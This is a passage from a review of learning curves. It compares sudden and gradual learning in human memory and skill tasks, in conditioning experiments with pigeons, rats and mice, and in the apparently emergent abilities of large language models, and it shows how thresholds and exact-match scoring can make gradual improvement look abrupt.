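They then fitted a model that gives each person an onset (the repetition at which recall begins to improve) and a rate (which determines how quickly it improves after that). An onset at the first repetition with a slow rate produces the traditional gradual curve, a late onset with a very fast rate produces a near-step, and the model can fit anything in between. It is called a mixture model because it treats the sample as two groups: people who learn the repeated list and people who never do. It estimates the size of each group and uses only the learners to estimate onsets and rates. Without that separation, the flat records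 of people who never learned would make learning look slower than it was for those who did.

The fitted curves stayed level for some time, then rose more steeply than the group averages. The squares and the consonants differed in how many people learned them and in when learning began, but once people had started, they improved at similar rates. Although the model allows learning to happen in a single repetition, Musfeld and Oberauer describe what follows the onset as a rapid but gradual build-up of memory.

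A late rise in performance looks more abrupt than an early one of the same length because it is shorter relative to the practice before it. People who start improving late therefore aren't necessarily faster learners, and an account of sudden learning needs separate explanations for the delay before improvement and the speed of improvement.

To explain why recall doesn't improve at first, Musfeld and Oberauer propose that people start to improve only when they notice the repetition. In their account, each showing leaves its own trace in memory. A later showing strengthens an earlier trace only if it reminds the person of it, and otherwise adds a separate trace. More traces make a reminder more likely, so unnoticed repetitions may bring the onset of improvement closer even while the learning curve is flat.

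After every trial, participants said whether they thought they had seen that list before. For everyone who both learned the repeated list and became aware of it, awareness came before the improvement or at the same time. That supports the proposal, although asking about repetition on every trial may itself have prompted people to look for it. Awareness may not be strictly necessary, since people in the consonant experiment who said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any repetition still improved very slightly. Studies of people with amnesia have given mixed results, but some patients learned repeated lists despite damage to brain areas that support the recognition of past events.

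Musfeld and Oberauer also reanalysed three older studies that had found no effect of awareness, and showed that this result depended on an arbitrary choice about how to fit the averages. The original analyses let the fitted line for the repeated list start above or below the line for the other lists, even though a list can't have an advantage the first time it appears. When both lines had to start from the same point, all three studies showed that aware participants learned far more than unaware ones.

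### Breaks in long practice

The largest collection of individual records comes from Lumosity, a website of brain-training games. Donner and Hardy analysed records from 22,460 people playing four games, which involved matching symbols to earlier ones, judging which way a bird was facing, or making words from given letters. In every game, a single power law explained more than 99% of the variation in the average curve. But according to *Power Steps to Perfection*, a Psychonomic Society article about the study, a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of people, depending on the game. Most of the others needed two or three power laws joined end to end.

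Players with at least one break in their learning curve improved gradually throughout the first piece, which typically lasted about 125 games over two or three months, so their learning wasn't all-or-none. Scores fell immediately at 78% of the breaks, but in more than 80% of cases the new curve overtook the old one within 50 games. Donner and Hardy think that players were switching to a strategy that was worse at first and better in the long run. If so, the change of strategy may have been sudden while its benefit arrived slowly, and a search for jumps in the score would miss the change.

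Some of these breaks may not be real, because a model that can add pieces will sometimes add them to fit noise. To test for this, Donner and Hardy created 4,000 artificial records with known numbers of pieces. A standard statistical criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, wrongly split 48% of the smooth records. Adding a stricter rule, which kept a break only if the rest of the record strongly supported it, reduced that figure to 18%, but it missed every break in 22% of the records that had them.

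If everyone had followed a single power law, the stricter rule should have classified about 82% of the records as smooth, but it classified only 14% to 22% that way. So the kind of noise in the simulation can't explain the result. But the simulation assumed that the noise in each score was independent of the noise in the next. Real players have good and bad weeks, and a run of bad scores could look like the start of a new power law. The rule could also split a smooth curve that isn't a power law, because two power laws can fit it better than one.

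Gaps in practice are an unlikely explanation for most of the breaks in the learning curves. *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, another analysis of Lumosity records, found a saw-tooth pattern in which each new session began below the level where the last one had ended. Performance then recovered within a few games, even after almost a year without practice. Donner and Hardy argued that forgetting could explain the drop in performance but not the later improvement beyond the old curve. They also found that breaks looked similar whether the games around them were close together or far apart in time. Forgetting an old routine might still make it easier to adopt a better one.

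The breaks improved the overall fit less than the 14% to 22% figure might suggest. With the estimated noise removed, a single power law explained 86% of the variation in scores, and the joined curves explained 91%. Most people's progress in these games was therefore close to smooth, though 500 scores were enough to detect departures from a smooth curve. The players had also chosen to play the same game at least 500 times, so they may have been unusually likely to experiment with new strategies.

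### Learning to see, and other candidates for gradual learning

Concept problems, rule tasks and repeated lists favour sudden learning because each contains a fact that a person can use almost as soon as they find it. Learning to detect a faint difference between two patterns involves no such fact, so perceptual skill is a natural place to look for individuals who improve gradually.

Cochrane and Green (2021), in *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models*, trained students for about an hour on each of two days. Some looked for an odd element in a briefly shown texture, and others judged whether clouds of dots were moving in the same direction. They fitted five smooth curves to each person's trial-by-trial record, and curves from the exponential family fit best for almost everyone. In the texture task, a simple exponential fit best for 95% of the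 people given an easy version and about 90% of those given a hard one. In the dot task, a more flexible curve fit best for 70% and 60% respectively, and nearly all of these people started slowly, sped up and then levelled off.

In the dot task, Cochrane and Green also found that a power function best fitted the average across people, although hardly any individual followed one. The individual curves had a different smooth form, so an average can misrepresent how individuals learn even when none of them learns in sudden steps.

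The study is weaker evidence against sudden learning than it first appears. None of the five candidate curves was a step or a series of steps, and the fitting procedure discouraged fits in which most of the learning took only a few trials. Even some of the smooth curves were hard to tell apart. When Cochrane and Green generated artificial records from a known exponential or power curve, their method often picked the wrong one, especially in the texture task. They had also excluded 50 of the 132 students for failing to learn. Those students might never have improved, but some could have started improving after the second day.

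*Refining the Law of Practice* compared how well different smooth curves describe the fall in response times with practice on a wide range of tasks, while allowing for differences between people. In a clear majority of cases, the best fit was a delayed exponential, in which people speed up slowly, then faster, then slowly again. Cochrane and Green found the same general shape for the dots, and it is a milder version of the late onsets in Hebb's task. A delay before the fastest improvement therefore seems common in human learning, including in tasks where nobody has shown a jump.

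Motor skill doesn't provide a clean contrast with rule learning either. People practising a fixed sequence of movements may perform erratically for a while before they settle into a better routine, and the group's curve doesn't show when this happens for each person. So the case for gradual learning in individuals rests mainly on how well smooth curves fit. It would be much stronger if someone fitted a step, a delayed rise and a smooth curve to the same trial-by-trial records, without excluding people who hadn't yet learned.

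## Evidence from animals, and the case for gradual learning

In the 1930s psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns while it still seems to be guessing. Suppose a rat must choose between a dark card and a light one, and food always lies behind the dark card. The rat may be right only half the time for many trials before it improves. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe the dispute as one between hypothesis testing and trial and error. Karl Lashley and Isadore Krechevsky thought that the rat tries out rules such as "always go left", and learns nothing about the cards until it tries a rule that involves them. Kenneth Spence thought that every rewarded choice makes the dark card slightly more attractive, but that a habit of going left hides this until the attraction is strong enough to override it. Both views allow a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise, so the learning curve couldn't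 show which was right. A better test was to move the food to the light card while the rat was still at chance, because the change wouldn't slow the learning of a rat that had learned nothing about the cards. In 1945 Spence reported that the change did slow rats' learning, which suggests that they had been learning about the cards while their scores were flat.

### Sudden onsets in pigeons and mice

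Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam made the best-known case for sudden learning in animals in *The learning curve* (2004). They analysed the records of 105 pigeons trained by autoshaping, a procedure in which a small disc on the wall lights up shortly before food arrives. The food comes whatever the bird does, but pigeons start to peck at the lit disc anyway.

To each bird's record they fitted a Weibull function, which can describe both gradual and sudden rises:

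R(t) = A(1 − e^(−(t/L)^S))

Here R(t) is the response rate on trial t, A is the final rate, L sets how late the rise comes and S sets how abrupt it is. When S is 1, the curve is an exponential that rises fastest at the start. As S grows, it becomes S-shaped and then approaches a step. The share of prior training that the rise takes up depends only on S, and is 95% when S is 1, 54% when S is 4 and 14% when S is 20. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam also ran change-point detection on each bird's cumulative record.

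Between 22% and 56% of the pigeons, depending on the analysis, went from almost no pecking to nearly their final rate in a single trial. But a quarter of the birds took more than 34 trials by one analysis and more than 62 by another. The three researchers also found abrupt, often step-like rises in rabbits and rats learning to blink at a signal, rats learning to visit a food hopper or find their way in a maze, and mice learning to swim to a hidden platform.

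The flat end of a group's learning curve can be as misleading as the slope before it. Pecking rose and then declined in 56 of the 105 pigeons. Efstathios Papachristos and Gallistel found similar instability in 2006, when they trained mice to expect food and counted how often each mouse poked its head into the feeder before the food arrived. In most mice, poking increased abruptly after a delay that varied widely between mice, but large, lasting increases and decreases remained common afterwards. The increases also tended to occur between sessions, so a night's rest or the mouse's hunger the next day may have contributed to them, as well as the last trial before the increase.

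Gallistel and his colleagues suggested that an animal gathers evidence about when food will come and starts to respond once the evidence passes a threshold. They conceded that a gradually growing association could produce the same jump if behaviour changes only within a narrow range of the association's strength. But then almost all of the learning would happen without changing behaviour, and the visible curve would show little about how fast the animal learned.

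### Gradual rises in rats and rabbits

Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, fitted the same Weibull function to data from rats and got a different result. He gave 23 rats 20 trials a day for 18 days. On each trial, a sound or light lasted 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the feeder during the signal, then subtracted the number of times it did so in the 30 seconds before the signal. He left out one rat that almost stopped responding after ten days.

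The other 22 rats reached 10% of their final rate on trial 24, on average, and needed another 129 trials to reach 90%, which is more than six days of training. Individual rats took anywhere from 7 to 357 trials. Harris illustrated two of them:

| Rat | Reached 10% | Reached 90% | Trials between | Share of prior training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rat 21, typical of many | trial 13 | trial 88 | 75 | 85% |
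| Rat 2, unusually late | trial 113 | trial 222 | 109 | 49% |

Rat 2's share is lower only because it started so late. Its rise took more trials than Rat 21's.

Part of the slow rise could have come from subtracting the rats' visits to the feeder between signals from their visits during signals. The rats visited less between signals as training went on, and this alone would make the difference grow. When Harris subtracted a fixed first-day baseline instead, the rise shortened to 97 trials. Counting only the last five seconds of each signal, when rats respond most, gave a rise of 116 trials.

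Harris then asked whether a standard theory of gradual learning could fit the same records. In that theory, as in the linear model that Bower tested, each trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between an association's strength and its maximum, so the largest gains come first. To explain the early delay, Harris added an old assumption that the animal does not respond until the strength passes a threshold. Above the threshold, the response rate equals the strength minus the threshold. Like the Weibull, this model has three adjustable numbers, and it fitted about as well. The Weibull explained 30.3% of the trial-to-trial variation on average and the threshold model 30.0%. For five-trial averages, the figures were 54.9% and 54.3%.

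A model of gradual learning can imitate almost any jump if its threshold is close enough to the maximum, as Gallistel's group had pointed out. Harris did need thresholds above 60% of the maximum for nine rats. For the rest, the threshold averaged 22%, so most of the growth in strength was visible in their behaviour. But a third model, with no threshold, fitted equally well, at 30.4%. In that model, a response depends on the strengths of several associations in a chain, multiplied together, so it stays weak until all of them have grown, even though each one grows fastest at the start. The fits therefore support a gradual rise in these rats but don't identify the mechanism behind it.

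A second experiment tested the threshold more directly. Harris trained 17 rats with two signals, one that always led to food and one that led to food a third of the time. If the threshold depends on how the rat responds and not on what it has learned about a signal, it should be the same for both. The results supported this, since two gradual curves with a common threshold described the data better than two separate Weibull functions once Harris penalised the extra parameter. Responding began after 21 trials with the reliable signal and 47 with the unreliable one. An evidence-gathering theory that Gallistel had helped to develop predicted a threefold difference, because the unreliable signal takes three times as many trials to deliver the same number of pellets. The observed difference was closer to twofold.

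Evidence from rabbits also supports gradual learning. *Magnitude and Timing of Nictitating Membrane Movements During Classical Conditioning* (Kehoe, Ludvig and colleagues, 2008) measured a conditioned response, the movement of the rabbit's third eyelid. Three groups of rabbits received the signal alone on 10%, 30% or 50% of trials. The timing of the movements stayed largely stable, while their size grew continuously along an S-shaped curve. This growth appeared in trial-by-trial plots for each rabbit, so group averaging can't explain it.

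### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the contrast between Gallistel's pigeons and Harris's rats may come from the response measured rather than the species. Pigeons hardly ever peck at a lit disc before training, so the first run of pecks is easy to recognise. Rats visit a feeder even when no signal is on, so researchers have to find the start of learning in the difference between two noisy counts. But Gallistel's group also reported abrupt rises in rats at feeders, so the response can't account for all of the contrast.

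The way researchers score a response can also make gradual learning look sudden. They generally treat the likelihood, size and speed of a rabbit's eyelid movements as interchangeable measures of learning. Garcia, Mauk and colleagues tested this assumption in *Covariation of Alternative Measures of Responding in Rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) Eyeblink Conditioning*. If a movement counts only once it passes a set size, a rabbit whose movements grow a little each day will score nothing for days and then begin to score on most trials. Kehoe and colleagues measured the size itself, so they could see growth that a yes-or-no score would miss.

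Noise can also create a jump where none occurred. In 2006, Morris and Bouton ran change-point detection on records of rats at a feeder, aligned the records on the change points and found a sharp rise from one trial to the next. Harris found the same in his 22 rats. He then generated artificial records from the smooth curve he had fitted to each rat, added random variation of a realistic size, and repeated the analysis. The artificial records showed an equally sharp rise, because change points, like other criteria for aligning records, tend to pick out moments when random variation happens to produce a rise.

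That simulation undermines the aligned curves, but it doesn't show that the real rats learned gradually. The evidence for gradual learning is the width of the fitted rises. Harris estimated that a rat's responding varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of half its final rate. If this variation is independent between trials, a steady climb over 12 trials differs from a single jump by only about two standard errors in one rat's record, while a climb over 129 trials differs by more than six. Harris's data therefore can't reliably distinguish a dozen-trial rise from a single jump in the fastest rats, but they exclude a single lasting jump in a typical rat.

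A rat could also produce a slow rise by responding fully on some trials and not at all on others, with full responses becoming more common. Its responding would then vary most about halfway up the curve. Harris found that the variation usually didn't change systematically during training, which counts against this explanation. Several smaller jumps spread over a hundred trials would be harder to rule out.

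### What determines when responding begins

*Information, certainty, and learning* reports a later experiment in which Harris and Gallistel trained 14 groups of rats to expect food after a small light came on inside the feeder. The groups differed in the average time between food deliveries, C, and the average time from the start of the light to the food, T. In one group, food came about once a minute and the light preceded it by 42 seconds, a ratio C/T of 1.5, so the light added little to what the rat already knew. In another, food came every 70 minutes and the light preceded it by 14 seconds, a ratio of 300.

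The ratio largely determined when responding began. The higher it was, the fewer trials the rats needed, and once Harris and Gallistel accounted for the ratio, neither C nor T made any further difference. In earlier experiments with pigeons, doubling the ratio roughly halved the number of trials needed. The rats followed a similar rule, except that the four groups with the highest ratios learned more slowly than it predicts. Those rats may simply have been slow to find the food. In a separate experiment, rats with no practice at the feeder took a median of 39 seconds to reach their first pellet, a delay that matters far more after a 14-second light than after a 42-second one.

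Some rats learned after only one pairing of light and food. In the 12 groups with ratios of 4.5 or more, 33 of 144 rats responded more during the light than overall from the second trial onwards. The difference was statistically significant in 30% of those 33, so this method securely identifies one-trial learning in only about ten rats.

Harris and Gallistel found that the shape of the rise did not fit either of their earlier positions well. They compared how well four curves fitted the trials on which each rat passed successive tenths of the way to its peak rate. A straight line fitted best overall. It strongly outperformed a step-like curve in 69% of rats, and the step-like curve strongly outperformed it in none. The line also strongly outperformed the curve that error-correcting theories predict in 59% of rats, while that curve strongly outperformed the line in 8%.

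However, this analysis measured only the increase in response rate from the trial at which a rat was already responding reliably more to the light than between lights, so it would miss a large jump at the onset of responding. It also left out rats whose rate rose by less than 0.1 responses per second after that trial, which could include rats that had gone almost straight to their peak rate.

Harris and Gallistel's second method had the opposite bias because, like change-point detection, it could describe a rise only as a series of steps, and it added a step only where the evidence for a change was very strong. With a ratio of 300, the records contained at most two steps in 126 trials, and the first often came straight after the first trial. With a ratio of 1.5, responding rose and fell many times on the way to its peak. Harris's experiment with 22 rats used a ratio of 10, towards the lower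 end of this range. The training schedule may be another reason his rats' learning looked less abrupt than that of other animals.

The two authors concluded that Gallistel's claim of an abrupt onset needed "a more nuanced view". They think a decision produces a large first increase in responding, usually followed by smaller ones. Their data fit that account, but the method that finds a steady climb starts after the first increase, and the method that finds the first increase can only detect steps. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about when responding begins than about how it changes afterward.

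It also found that after long training, rats' final response rate was proportional to how quickly food followed the light (1/T), regardless of the ratio C/T. One group's average can therefore rise faster than another's because its rats start responding earlier or because they end up responding more, and these have different causes.

### Knowledge that rewarded performance conceals

All these experiments infer what an animal has learned from what it does when food or water is at stake. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) tested whether this behavior is a fair measure of learning. They trained 14 mice to lick a spout for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Each day, in the middle of several hundred ordinary trials, they removed the spout for 20 to 40 probe trials and recorded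 whether the mice still made licking movements.

Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the mice seemed to have barely begun to learn when the spout was in place, licking after 96% of the rewarded tones and 82% of the unrewarded ones. In probe trials, with the spout removed, they licked after 93% of the rewarded tones and only 19% of the unrewarded ones. When the spout was put back the same day, the mice again licked after most of the unrewarded tones, so the probe trials hadn't taught them to hold back.

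Kuchibhotla's team followed seven mice throughout training. The mice reached expert performance after an average of 1,765 trials when measured on probe trials, and 4,728 when measured on rewarded trials. They also differed much less from each other on probe trials. During the first 500 trials they told the tones apart poorly in both conditions, so it is unlikely that they could hear or understand the difference from the start. Kuchibhotla and colleagues therefore distinguish acquisition (learning which tone leads to water) from expression (using that knowledge when water is available).

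In a version of the task where mice pressed a lever, their responses to the unrewarded tone also fell, from 80% on rewarded trials to 38% on probes. The spout appeared only briefly to deliver water, so the drop probably wasn't just because a spout in front of a thirsty mouse provokes licking. Freely moving rats gave similar results with a tone that predicted food unless a light came first. Early in training, they spent 61% of the test period at the food cup after the tone alone and 50% after the light and tone, compared with 70% and 31% when there was no food. Two ferrets also did better on probes, though a sample of two is weak evidence on its own.

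An experiment with people makes the gap harder to interpret. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues, 2022), 60 volunteers learned which of 12 computer-drawn figures called for a button press. They won money for correct presses and lost money for wrong ones. When the experimenters stopped giving feedback, wrong presses fell by 15 percentage points and correct presses by 8, so the volunteers appeared to tell the figures apart better.

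Kurtenbach's team compared several models of these choices. In the best one, the improvement came from a lower general willingness to press, with no change in how strongly people relied on what they had learned. This can reduce wrong presses more than correct ones. If someone is almost certain to press for the right figures, a little caution hardly affects those presses, but it prevents many presses for figures they are less sure about.

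In the mice, the drop was much more one-sided. Licking fell from 82% to 19% after the unrewarded tone, but only from 96% to 93% after the rewarded one. In the kind of choice model that Kurtenbach and colleagues used, a general reluctance to lick that was strong enough to cause the first drop would also have cut licking after the rewarded tone to little more than 50%. Lapses of attention could explain part of this difference, if they were the only reason the mice sometimes didn't lick after the rewarded tone. But even if removing the spout only calmed the mice, calmness can't make an animal respond differently to two tones it hasn't learned to tell apart, so the mice must have known the difference while they were still licking after both.

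More sensitive measures can also detect some of this knowledge on rewarded trials. According to Moore and Kuchibhotla, well before mice stop licking after the unrewarded tone, they start to hesitate before they lick. Researchers would miss this hesitation if they recorded only whether the mice licked.

Acquisition and expression can therefore follow different curves, and a late rise in rewarded performance may reflect a change in how an animal uses knowledge it already has. Moore and Kuchibhotla argue that acquisition itself is also step-like, with improvements that take only a few dozen trials. The mouse experiment can't show the timing of the change that precisely. The mice went through at least 270 rewarded trials in each session, and one mouse whose full record Kuchibhotla and colleagues plotted had probe trials in only 6 sessions, compared with 24 sessions of rewarded training. That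 mouse's probe scores could look the same whether it learned the difference in a single trial or gradually over several hundred.

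## How thresholds and scoring rules make gradual change look sudden

The mice that licked after both tones knew more than their scores suggested. One explanation for such delays is the threshold that Harris fitted to the rats' records, an idea that goes back to Clark Hull in the 1940s. If V(t) is the strength of an association after t trials and θ is the threshold, the response is the strength minus the threshold, and never below zero:

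R(t) = max(0, V(t) − θ)

In error-correcting theories, V(t) = λ(1 − e^(−kt)), where λ is the greatest possible strength and k sets the speed of learning.

Behaviour usually has a ceiling too. Suppose λ is 1, k is 0.01, and the animal starts to respond at a strength of 0.60 and responds as much as it can at 0.65. The strength grows fastest at the start, but the animal doesn't respond until trial 92 and reaches its maximum by trial 105. The rise in its behaviour from 10% to 90% of the maximum takes up about 10% of the training needed to reach the 90% level, while the same rise in strength takes up 95%.

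An observer can't infer the strength from this behaviour. Outside those 13 trials, the record shows only that the strength was below 0.60 or above 0.65. The record would be the same if the strength had stayed at zero for 91 trials and then jumped to 0.60, or if it had started at 0.26 and grown in a nearly straight line. Even within the 13 trials, the observer can't tell how fast the strength grew without knowing the width of the window, which could be 0.05 or 0.50. This is why Gallistel's group thought that little could be learned about learning from the learning curve if the window was narrow.

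Scoring rules can make a language model's gradual improvement look sudden, because many of them give no credit unless an answer is entirely right.

### The abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of these abilities from published tests. Typically, models scored near chance across a wide range of sizes, and then a larger model did much better.

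On a set of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored clearly above it. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

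Wei and colleagues also counted techniques that help only large models as examples of sudden gains. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly only when the model had around 100 billion parameters. Further training on written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although another group soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

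"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" notes that scoring could explain part of the sudden gains. Exact match, which gives 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else, can hide a series of small improvements. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But the paper calls this explanation incomplete, because many of the jumps occurred on classification tests, where the model only has to choose among a few options.

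### Scoring the same answers in a different way

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the suspicion precise in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent. It then gets all m tokens right with probability p^m. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
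| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by 19 points and exact match by 80. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, exact match is about 0.001, so a model would score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten. A short test therefore adds another threshold, below which small gains in exact match usually don't show up in the score.

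Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and found a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^m predicts, where p is the chance of getting each token right and m is the number of tokens. However, the four models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the experiment couldn't show how performance changed between those two sizes.

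The paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed BIG-Bench and found possible jumps under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two rules accounted for more than 92% of the cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model rates the right option highest and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two rules. If most results use them, most jumps would appear under them even if scoring had nothing to do with the jumps.

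For LaMDA, they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also warned that a search through more than 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families will turn up some jumps by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

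Finally, they produced sudden jumps in tasks where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. They produced a similar jump in networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for getting every character in a set right.

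The vision experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but they don't prove that this caused any particular jump in a language model. The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

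### How steep a curve exact match can produce

The formula also limits how much of a gain's suddenness exact-match scoring can explain. If L is the loss per token on an answer of m tokens, p is e^(−L) and exact match is e^(−mL). Exact match reaches 10% when mL is 2.30 and 90% when mL is 0.105. The loss must therefore fall by a factor of 22 between those points, however long the answer is.

If the loss is proportional to N^(−a), where N is the model's size, then size must grow by a factor of 22^(1/a) to raise exact match from 10% to 90%. That factor is 22 if a is 1, about 480 if a is 0.5, and about 25 trillion if a is 0.1. For the rise to happen within a tenfold increase in size, a would have to be about 1.3, but exponents for aggregate loss are generally well below 0.5.

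If the loss follows a power law, a longer answer shifts the rise in accuracy to larger models but doesn't make it narrower on a logarithmic axis of model size. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) associates longer chains of steps with sharper apparent thresholds, and they are sharper when accuracy is plotted against p, the chance of getting each token right. Accuracy on a one-token answer rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.10 to 0.90, while a ten-token answer makes the same gain as p goes from 0.79 to 0.99. Under the power law, both changes in p require increasing model size by the same factor.

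Exact match can thus explain why improvement stays invisible for so long. But the score will jump from one model size to the next only if the models tested are far apart in size or loss on the task falls much faster than aggregate loss. If the task loss does fall that fast, the scoring rule doesn't fully explain the jump, because the rapid drop in loss still needs an explanation.

The argument also assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Many systems instead use greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token. If the right token has a probability of 0.4 and no other token exceeds 0.3, a greedy model is right every time. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) therefore replaces p with the chance that the right token is among the model's k most probable ones. The negative logarithm of that chance also falls as a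 power of model size, and multiplying it by the answer's length again gives an S-shaped curve. The algebra is unchanged, so the same limit on steepness applies.

### What accuracy per token leaves out

Accuracy per token is itself an average, over positions and over questions. An average of 0.90 on ten-token answers can go with very different exact-match scores:

| How the errors fall | Accuracy per token | Exact match |
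| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, on any token | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All together, in one answer out of ten | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always on the same hard token | 0.90 | 0 |

If a model with the last pattern learns the hard token in one step, exact match jumps from 0 to 1 and accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 1. The change is real, and exact match shows it in full, while the per-token score averages it with nine tokens the model already knew. In arithmetic, the hard token might be a digit that depends on a carry. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledged that errors aren't independent, though their formula still matched the overall pattern of GPT-3's scores.

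Another objection is that some uses require the whole answer to be correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For these uses, the change from 35% to 90% in the first table changes what the model is good for, even if nothing sudden happened inside it. How sudden the change is depends on how people use the model. Someone who can reliably check answers and make ten independent attempts would get at least one right answer 68% of the time at a per-token accuracy of 0.80, and 99% of the time at 0.90. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the re-scoring had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

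### Capabilities that appear at a particular loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the strongest early test of the scoring explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, varying the amount of text and the number of parameters, which ranged from 300 million to 32 billion. They then plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on more text or large models trained on less.

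On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues suggested that these benchmarks were harder. The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the delay, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

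"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" tests whether all-or-nothing scoring was responsible by re-scoring MMLU and C-Eval with the probability a model gives the correct option. Like accuracy, that probability stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but only towards the value a model gets by giving every option equal probability. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75, and a model that is certain of a wrong option scores 2. A small model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could have the same cause.

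Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. In their formula, which resembles the psychologists' threshold, performance above chance is zero until the loss falls below a value η, and then it rises as the loss falls further. If loss follows a scaling law in model size N, L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a fitted constant, the ability appears at N = N₀(η − E)^(−1/α).

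This is good evidence of a late onset but poor evidence of a sudden rise. By their description, performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. The climb would look even slower against training time, because each further drop in loss takes longer than the one before. They marked the mathematics problems by exact match and didn't apply the continuous scores to them. Another developer's models could reach the same abilities at a loss other than 2.2, because loss depends on the training text and on how a program divides that text into tokens.

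### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) treated continuous scores such as the Brier score as a way to recover smooth, predictable progress. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) qualified this in a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They examined five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's score tracked its training compute.

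Researchers first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total probability of the listed options, as benchmarks do, reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the correlation further.

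Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.5. As models grow, right and wrong options tend to become more probable together, but by very different amounts. If a larger model raises the right option from 0.001 to 0.01 and a wrong one from 0.0005 to 0.02, the loss on the right option improves greatly, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

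In a multiple-choice question, the threshold is the probability of the most likely wrong option, and it moves as the model changes. These movements can make even a continuous score unpredictable. They don't cancel out when researchers average over questions, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

The same analysis allows another interpretation of the delay on MMLU. Du and colleagues measure the probability of the correct option relative to the other options, so this measure stays at 25% while all four options become more probable at the same rate. A model could steadily learn what kind of answer fits a question and still be unable to tell which answer is right. Whether that counts as gradual progress on the exam depends on what the exam is meant to measure.

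### Newer tests and replies

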